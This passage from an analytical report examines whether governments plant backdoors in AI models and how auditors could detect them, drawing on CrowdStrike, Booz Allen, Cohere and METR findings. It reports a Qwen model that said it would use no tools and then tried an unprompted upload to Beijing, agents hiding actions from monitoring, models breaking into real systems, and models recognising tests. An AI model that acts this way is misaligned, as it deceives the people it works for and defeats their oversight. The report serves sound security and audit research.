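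An outsider who can only poison training data can't get the same protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves this for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels, or responses, attached to poisoned examples. If training can teach a model a secret rule from these examples, an auditor with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

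Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. An easy rule depended on the number in one secret position. After 10,000 trigger examples, the models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and an auditor with the same number of examples reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers with a secret key. On this rule, both the models and the auditor were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

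The proof assumes that the auditor already has typical examples of the trigger, which are usually the hardest thing to get. Kaneko also tried starting from the weights alone, using an existing search method to propose triggers. This worked for most triggers made of up to eight separate strings but usually failed with ten.

How a government gains access to the model therefore matters. If the ministry can only plant text on the web, its backdoor has no cryptographic protection against an auditor who obtains enough examples. If someone inside the company helps, the ministry could edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers, and the proof would no longer apply.

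Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead of searching the finished model. The client would supply the random numbers used in training, and the developer would prove mathematically that it had followed the agreed procedure. This takes much more computing than normal training. It also works only if the client chooses the procedure and the data, because a developer who chose them could include a backdoor and still produce a valid proof.

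## Has a government backdoor been found in any AI model?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a backdoor that a government planted in an AI model or ordered a developer to plant. According to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), the journalist Viola Zhou reported for Rest of World in August 2026 that no major Chinese model had a publicly documented security backdoor, although US officials were giving backdoors as a reason to restrict such models. In October a Canadian company caught an Alibaba model trying to upload a file to a server in Beijing, but this probably has an innocent explanation.

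The lack of a public case is only modest reassurance, because current methods could easily miss a carefully hidden backdoor. In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison (2025) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that without the training data, nobody can conclusively rule out that an open-weight model adds backdoors to the code it writes.

Public debate often runs together four kinds of finding, for which the evidence differs greatly:

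| Finding | What it means | Public evidence about Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | The model withholds or slants information | Strong, from many tests |
| Weak security | The model is easy to misuse or writes flawed code | Good for some models, though American models write flawed code too |
| Data transfer | Users' information goes to somebody else | Clear for hosted services; one blocked attempt by a downloaded model |
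| Planted backdoor | Somebody deliberately built in a hidden rule or means of access | None |

DeepSeek's hosted chatbot stores users' data in China. Its privacy policy discloses this, so the storage itself is not a backdoor, but Chinese intelligence agencies could demand the data.

### What US officials allege

In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to The Indian Express (*Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*).

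The joint report that Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino published on November 20 is more cautious. It finds that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). This is true, but it would also be true of a model with no backdoor. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the report's account of specific risks "a bit handwavy" and suspects that hard-to-detect problems are a risk with any AI system.

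The chairmen may know more than they published. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they drew on classified briefings as well as hearings and agency advisories. Their report also has a classified annex, but outsiders can't assess it, so it doesn't change the public record.

The chairmen compare Chinese models with equipment from the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, which the United States is removing from its networks at great expense. The comparison supports their point about the cost of dependence better than a claim about backdoors. Lawfare notes that there is no publicly confirmed case, even for Huawei, of a state using a backdoor for espionage.

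CAISI, the US government's evaluation centre, has published much more specific results, but they concern problems other than backdoors. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These weaknesses are serious, but anyone can exploit them, so a spy who wanted private access would be unlikely to choose them.

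In a more recent capability assessment, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, described Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The closest thing to evidence of a behavioural backdoor comes from the American security company CrowdStrike. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects sensitive in China.

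The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt. One version told the model only that it was an assistant that generates code. The others added an irrelevant phrase, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran every combination five times, or 30,250 runs in total. They used the downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's own filters could not have affected the answers.

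Without an added phrase, 19% of the programs had severe security flaws. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms:

$$\frac{27.2 - 19}{19} \approx 0.43$$

CrowdStrike calls this increase "almost 50%". Just Security later wrote that the likelihood rises "by as much as half", which readers could mistake for a claim that half the code is insecure. Each version of the prompt had 250 runs, so the difference is about 20 more flawed programs.

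The Tibet figure on its own is weak evidence, because with 121 versions, some will look bad by luck. If the true rate were 19% for all of them, the worst would typically score about 25%. If it were 21%, which a baseline of only 250 runs can't exclude, the worst would typically score between 27% and 28%, about the same as the Tibet example. This simple calculation somewhat exaggerates the role of luck, because every version used the same 50 tasks.

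In the Lawfare article *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking because it gave a figure for one very specific scenario but no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other prompts about Tibet. He also noted that a Western open-weight model wrote vulnerable code 16% of the time at baseline, so R1 was not unusually insecure in ordinary use.

CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure. A pattern across related subjects is harder to attribute to chance. Its lists of phrases are consistent with each of these subjects appearing in 12 versions of the prompt, or 3,000 runs. If so, an average for each subject would be much more informative than the single example. CrowdStrike does not give those averages or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons it made.

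Another AI model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Its mistakes would not create a false difference if it made the same ones with and without the political phrases, but 85 answers are too few to check this well.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur group, using a prompt with several sensitive phrases. The site worked, but anyone could open its administration page without logging in. When the researchers repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. The flaws were milder when they asked for a football fan club's website. The contrast is larger here, but the researchers had built the prompt from phrases they already knew to be effective.

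CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions may have led it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, which may have made its code less secure. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

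The size of the effect is also evidence against sabotage. About 48 of the 68 flawed programs in the Tibet test would have been expected without any mention of Tibet. A saboteur would want a particular flaw to appear reliably, to know how to break in. A somewhat higher rate of assorted mistakes would be much less useful, and any other hacker could exploit them too.

### A later test with other models

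In May 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, ran a similar study on four newer Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. On one task, writing an internal administration console, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced 130% more vulnerabilities. The increases for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 20% or less. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed no change and produced the fewest vulnerabilities overall, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026).

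This supports the general idea that irrelevant details about the user can affect code quality. It does not replicate the result about Tibet, because the models were different and the main comparison was about American government users. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so the 130% figure probably comes from a small number of programs. Because of refusals, it could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs, and a model that refuses some tasks more than others can end up being scored on an easier or harder set of tasks.

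The appendix also contradicts itself by stating that every Chinese model refused the China-related version of each sensitive task "in all cases" while listing a mean refusal rate of 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro on such tasks.

Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher quoted by Fox News, called the prompts unnatural because a real agent would be unlikely to tell a model that they work for the FBI. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is good testing practice. An unnatural prompt can reveal a real rule in the model, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter that rule.

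One of Booz Allen's examples suggests that conflicting instructions could lead a model to write bad code without any sabotage. When asked for missile-defence software, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work in its written reasoning but wrote the code anyway. The code had more flaws than usual and called on six software components that didn't exist. Booz Allen itself states that the models "did not generate backdoors".

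### A blocked upload to Beijing

On October 26, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. According to *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but it then listed the files in a temporary folder, looked for transfer programs and tried to upload a short test text. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

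The behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000, and repeating the same prompt produced a correct rule. Even so, a service that handles 10 million calls a week could have up to 100 attempts in that time.

Cohere looked for a trigger by writing the start of the network command and letting the model finish it hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model used the address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions that named a server on its watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. Because Cohere started the command itself, these figures don't measure how often the model would start such a suspicious command on its own.

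Developers train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces. If Alibaba's simulations routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that Cohere published its raw records, and that one early sceptic who read them found strong evidence that the model makes up suspicious addresses but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said that Cohere's own models had also developed odd behaviours in training.

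Cohere can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. It also has a commercial interest in the answer. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* notes that Cohere sells "sovereign AI" to governments in competition with models like Qwen. Cohere's records still show that a downloaded model can try to contact an outside server unprompted, so a company that runs one should restrict the model's network access whatever the cause.

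In July 2026, a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Tabnak's *مراقب «اسب تروآ» در عصر هوش مصنوعی باشید*, an Iranian commentary that takes China's side, says that several versions sent users' locations and identifiers to remote servers without telling them. It also reports that a member of the Claude Code team said the feature was meant to stop account abuse and detect distillation. The dispute concerns the software around the model. Undisclosed data collection would be a legitimate complaint, but the commentary offers no evidence that a government ordered it or received the data.

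### What proof looked like in cryptography

Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, shows how the evidence for a suspected government backdoor can become strong. Encryption needs random numbers that an eavesdropper can't predict. The NSA designed the method, and NIST published it as part of a standard in 2006.

The standard fixed two points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but extremely hard to work out which number somebody used. The generator holds a secret number *s* and repeats these steps:

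1. Multiply *Q* by *s*, and output most of the digits of the resulting point's first coordinate.
2. Multiply *P* by *s*, and use that point's first coordinate as the next secret number.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, pointed out what would happen if whoever chose the points knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person could reconstruct the point *sQ* from the output, trying at most about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and multiply it by *d*:

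$$d\,(sQ) = s\,(dQ) = sP$$

This gives the generator's next secret number, which is enough to predict all later output. Shumow and Ferguson showed that the design allowed a backdoor, and any cryptographer could check the algebra. They did not accuse anyone of having kept the number needed to use it.

Six years later, in September 2013, the New York Times reported that NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using the generator and dropped it in 2014. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

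Nobody outside the agency has produced the number *d*, so the evidence is incomplete even in this case. But the design had a specific weakness, and the leaked documents described a programme to create such weaknesses. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that somebody had replaced the point *Q* in Juniper's version of the generator, which could have let whoever made the change read customers' encrypted traffic.

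### The equivalent for a model

For an AI model, the equivalent of the 2007 finding would be a trigger that other teams could test on the same published weights. The trigger should work on new tasks, and similar phrases should have little or no effect. The behaviour it causes should also be useful to someone who knows about it. R1's assorted mistakes do not meet this standard, but a model would meet it if it put the same hidden password into every login page it wrote for a Tibetan organisation.

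A fairly small test could check CrowdStrike's result. If the true rates of insecure code are 19% without the Tibet phrase and 27.2% with it, a test of about 550 programs of each kind would detect the difference nine times out of ten. The testers would have to choose the phrase in advance and write new tasks. A positive result would show that the phrase makes the code less secure, but not why.

To show intent, investigators would need evidence from the developer, such as training examples that pair the trigger with the flaw and records of who added them. This evidence matters more for a model than it did for Dual_EC_DRBG, because training produces many strange behaviors that nobody planned. Even a complete set of poisoned examples could have come from a criminal or a disgruntled employee. To attribute the backdoor to a government, investigators would also need evidence like the Snowden documents,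 such as a written order, a record of payment or testimony from a participant.

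## Who could audit a model when the government itself is the suspect?

Auditors usually assume that the developer may be hiding something and that the government wants it found. The second assumption fails if the government ordered the hidden change. In the Velm case, one office could approve the chatbot while the transport ministry has the developer make it protect the minister. The approving office might not know about this, or it might know and ignore it. Either way, its approval would reassure people about a model that misleads them.

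A secrecy order can also silence an auditor. Britain's ban on disclosing notices covers a company's employees and people engaged for its business, so it probably covers a hired auditor who learns of a notice. An auditor who discovers the change by testing the model could describe the model's behaviour without mentioning any notice, but the auditor's contract may let the company remove that description from the report.

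### Who has access, and who can publish

| Auditor | Access | Independence from the suspect government | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government's own evaluators | Often good, by agreement with the developer | Weak | Officials decide |
| Auditors the developer hires or invites | Potentially the best, including internal records | Fair, but secrecy law may bind them | Depends on the contract |
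| A foreign state's institute | Usually the public service or open weights | Good, unless the governments cooperate | Its own government decides |
| Academics | Usually the public service or open weights | Good, if they work abroad or their university protects them | High |
| Users of open weights | The weights, but not the filters or records | Good | High |

American and British government evaluators tested a model together for the first time in 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they examined the biological, cyber and software abilities of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tests of those abilities would not reveal whether a chatbot protects a minister. The American evaluators worked for the Commerce Department, as their successors at CAISI still do, and that department imposed the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic. The evaluators may be entirely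 honest, but if they found a change ordered by an American agency, they would have to report it to the same administration.

A foreign institute avoids this problem, and even an ally may object in public, as the United States did to Britain's demand on Apple. But a foreign government may also want its institute to find a backdoor. American officials are already arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, so a CAISI finding of a backdoor in one would be more convincing if a laboratory in a third country reproduced it.

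Academics measured much of the known censorship in Chinese models without asking the developers' permission. Users of open weights can also examine a model and publish what they find without permission, as Cohere did with its records of the Qwen model's attempted upload. Neither group can normally see who wrote a training example or why.

Auditors working inside an AI company might be able to check its model for government interference. In October 2026 Anthropic gave company computers, office space and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, this access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

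The first two exclusions matter a good deal because customer data could show that one reporter's account gets different answers, and a secret government order would probably go straight to the company's lawyers. The order itself might not be privileged, but their advice about it usually would be.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Unlike those examiners, METR does not work for the state, which is an advantage if the state is the suspect.

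Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the developer or depend on it. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though developers give it free use of their models. The developer still chooses who reviews it. A commercial auditor also has to consider its next contract, and a large consultancy such as Accenture, which Anthropic has also brought in, sells services to governments.

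### What METR could say about withheld evidence

METR's recent reviews show how much an outsider can tell the public about evidence the public can't see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims Anthropic didn't intend. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

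Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So a reviewer can at least tell readers which way the withheld evidence points, though readers have to take this on trust. The reviewers in turn depended on Anthropic, because they could not have seen an instruction that was left out of the internal report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", the category closest to a secret loyalty, is low, but the public version covers it in less than a page.

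METR had far more access for a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It also negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on that material, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal, METR says in a statement translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Thezvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include an analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

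OpenAI's terms were stricter. For three weeks in July and August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside the company. They found flaws, including a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it and had not verified the company's fixes.

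If an auditor at Velm's chatbot company found the ministry's letter, the October review's terms would let the company block the whole publication. OpenAI's terms would let it delete the passage without readers ever learning of the deletion. The rights METR had in its larger Anthropic study would let the auditor write that the company had removed something important to the conclusions, which might prompt journalists to ask questions.

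But a contract can't override a secrecy law, which may forbid even that hint. One possible way round this is a routine statement whose absence readers would notice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. If a later report left out such a statement, readers could suspect a problem. Internet companies have tried using similar statements, called "warrant canaries", to signal surveillance orders. The law is unclear on whether a government could force someone to keep publishing a false one.

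Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a system has secret loyalties. This is less of a problem for narrow questions, such as whether a company is running the same weights that an auditor tested.

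### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
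2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

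CNA reports that the companies agreed at the December 3 meeting to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. They also agreed to announce by then how they will introduce the internal controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

No part of the accord is designed to reveal government instructions. The first layer focuses on cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. None of the four layers requires a company to disclose government requests, publish the auditor's findings or protect employees who speak up.

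The layers could still expose an instruction by accident. An internal team unaware of the ministry's request might notice that the chatbot treats reporters differently and report this as a fault. Directors might then learn of the request, and one could insist on going to court. But if the managers who agreed to the change also define what counts as a fault, they can tell the team that the behaviour is intended.

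The government has a conflict of interest in this arrangement. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force responsible for AI policy, and its other leaders include a senior Pentagon official, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Clayton said in October that the group had set out "a protocol and path" to ensure companies implement the accord, RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports.

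Scott Kupor, another leader of the White House AI task force, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This makes sense if the company is the suspect. But if an intelligence agency had requested the change to the model, the officials checking the audit would include the agency's own superiors.

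State laws may eventually reduce this dependence on the federal government. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions safety audits under Illinois law and new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. But a federal secrecy order could still bind an auditor validated by California.

### Which safeguards would expose a hidden change?

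Each proposed safeguard covers some of the ways a state could alter a model, and a state that knows about the safeguard can often choose a way it doesn't cover.

| Safeguard | What it could expose | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Published behaviour rules | Filters, instructions or training that contradict the rules | Vague rules, or behaviour that testers never trigger |
| Tamper-evident training records | Planted examples, and later attempts to delete them | Data that never enters the records, or examples that look harmless |
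| Proof of which model is running | A secret swap or an unannounced update | A backdoor already in the audited version |
| Comparison across countries and dates | A filter for one country, or a change after an order | The same change everywhere, or one limited to a few accounts |
| Whistleblower protection | Any change that employees know about | Criminal secrecy laws, or a very small circle of people |
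| Public reporting of government demands | Formal orders and written requests | Secrecy orders and telephone calls |
| Court review | Unlawful orders | Nobody who knows about the order is willing or able to sue |

Published rules are useful because outsiders can compare the model's answers with them. If the developer promises that the model will answer questions about public spending accurately, a bland reply about Velm breaks that promise. Almost any answer would comply with a promise only to "follow local requirements".

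Tamper-evident records use a hash, a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. For each new batch of training data, the program combines the batch with the previous hash:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, d_n)$$

Here *d* is the batch, *H* is the hashing method and *n* is the batch's place in the sequence. Altering one old example changes the hash of its batch and every later hash. Suppose the developer sends each new hash to a university abroad. If somebody later deletes the dialogues about Velm, the hashes of the remaining data will no longer match the university's copies, even though the university has never seen the data.

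The hashes can't prove that the records were complete. An engineer could train the model on an extra batch of data and leave it out of the records. An auditor might catch this by repeating part of the training from the recorded data and comparing the resulting weights, but this is expensive and works only if training gives nearly the same result each time.

Complete records also help when the company has searched them badly. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The scan missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic discovered the omission only while assembling material requested by METR, an outside organization. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million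 transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. The fourth case dated from January, so Anthropic would not have found it if it had deleted its logs after six months.

A hosted service can prove which model it is running by using chips that sign a statement identifying the weights and software they have loaded. The auditor compares this statement with the checksum of the audited version. If the statement doesn't cover the system prompt, the government can add instructions there without failing this check. The method also relies on signing keys controlled by the chipmaker, which may have to obey the same government.

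Auditors can compare the service across countries and dates without the company's cooperation. Volunteers in several countries could ask the same questions every week and save the answers. An auditor would first suspect a local filter if the Velm story disappeared only from the domestic service, and would look at the new weights and prompt if it disappeared everywhere after one update.

Many routes require at least one insider, which makes whistleblowers valuable. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, recounts how David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and publicly criticised the company's safety culture. An engineer who revealed a secret government notice would risk prosecution, even if they were protected from being fired.

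Such an engineer needs someone they can lawfully tell. British law allows disclosures to the judges who oversee surveillance. A disclosure could expose officials who went beyond an approved notice, but it would help less if those judges had approved the change.

Public reports of government demands would be more useful if they separated requests for users' data from requests to change a model, but no report will include requests that officials make informally in conversation. Court review is also slow. Even in Apple's case, the British tribunal did not confirm the notice until about 22 months after the Home Office imposed it.

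### One audit, from public rules to private records

No single auditor is well placed to do the whole audit. For the Velm chatbot, foreign academics could do the first three stages, and an independent evaluator working inside the company could do the last two. Before they start, the company should preserve its records and give hashes of them to somebody abroad. Otherwise, people who hear about the audit could remove evidence from the records before anyone reads them.

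1. **Public rules.** The auditors read the country's content laws, the approval requirements, the developer's published behaviour rules and any reports of government demands. They write down how the chatbot should answer questions about Velm. If they find no rule against discussing the bridge, there could still be a secret order or an informal request.

2. **The service.** They ask about Velm and comparable bridges from different countries, accounts and languages, repeat the questions over several weeks, and record the traffic that reaches the browser. If the service gives full answers throughout, it could still treat particular people differently or give officials secret access to the logs.

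3. **The outputs.** They test how the chatbot treats the minister, the president and other possible principals, and vary who the user appears to be. A clean result covers only the names and conditions they tried. The model may also have recognised the test. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may do this more often than researchers can detect, as Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports.

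4. **The weights.** The evaluator first confirms that these are the weights the service runs, then compares them with an earlier version, examines the activations and searches for triggers. If nothing turns up, the builder may have trained the backdoor to evade these methods, or put the rule in the system prompt or a filter instead.

5. **The records.** The evaluator checks the training data against the hashes and reads the edit history of the prompt and filters. The evaluator also looks at who approved each update and who can read the chat logs, and interviews employees in private, which METR has asked developers to allow. A clean result still leaves open a false record, an order that the lawyers withheld or a telephone call that nobody wrote down.

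With invented figures, suppose the auditors begin with a 10% suspicion of a hidden change. If there is one, the last four stages have independent chances of 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of detecting it. All four would miss it 25.2% of the time. Assuming that a clean model always passes, a completely clean audit reduces the suspicion to about 2.7%:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.252}{0.1 \times 0.252 + 0.9} \approx 0.027$$

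A capable state would have prepared for the audit. If its preparations cut the chance of detection to 5% at each stage, the same clean result would reduce the suspicion only to about 8%.
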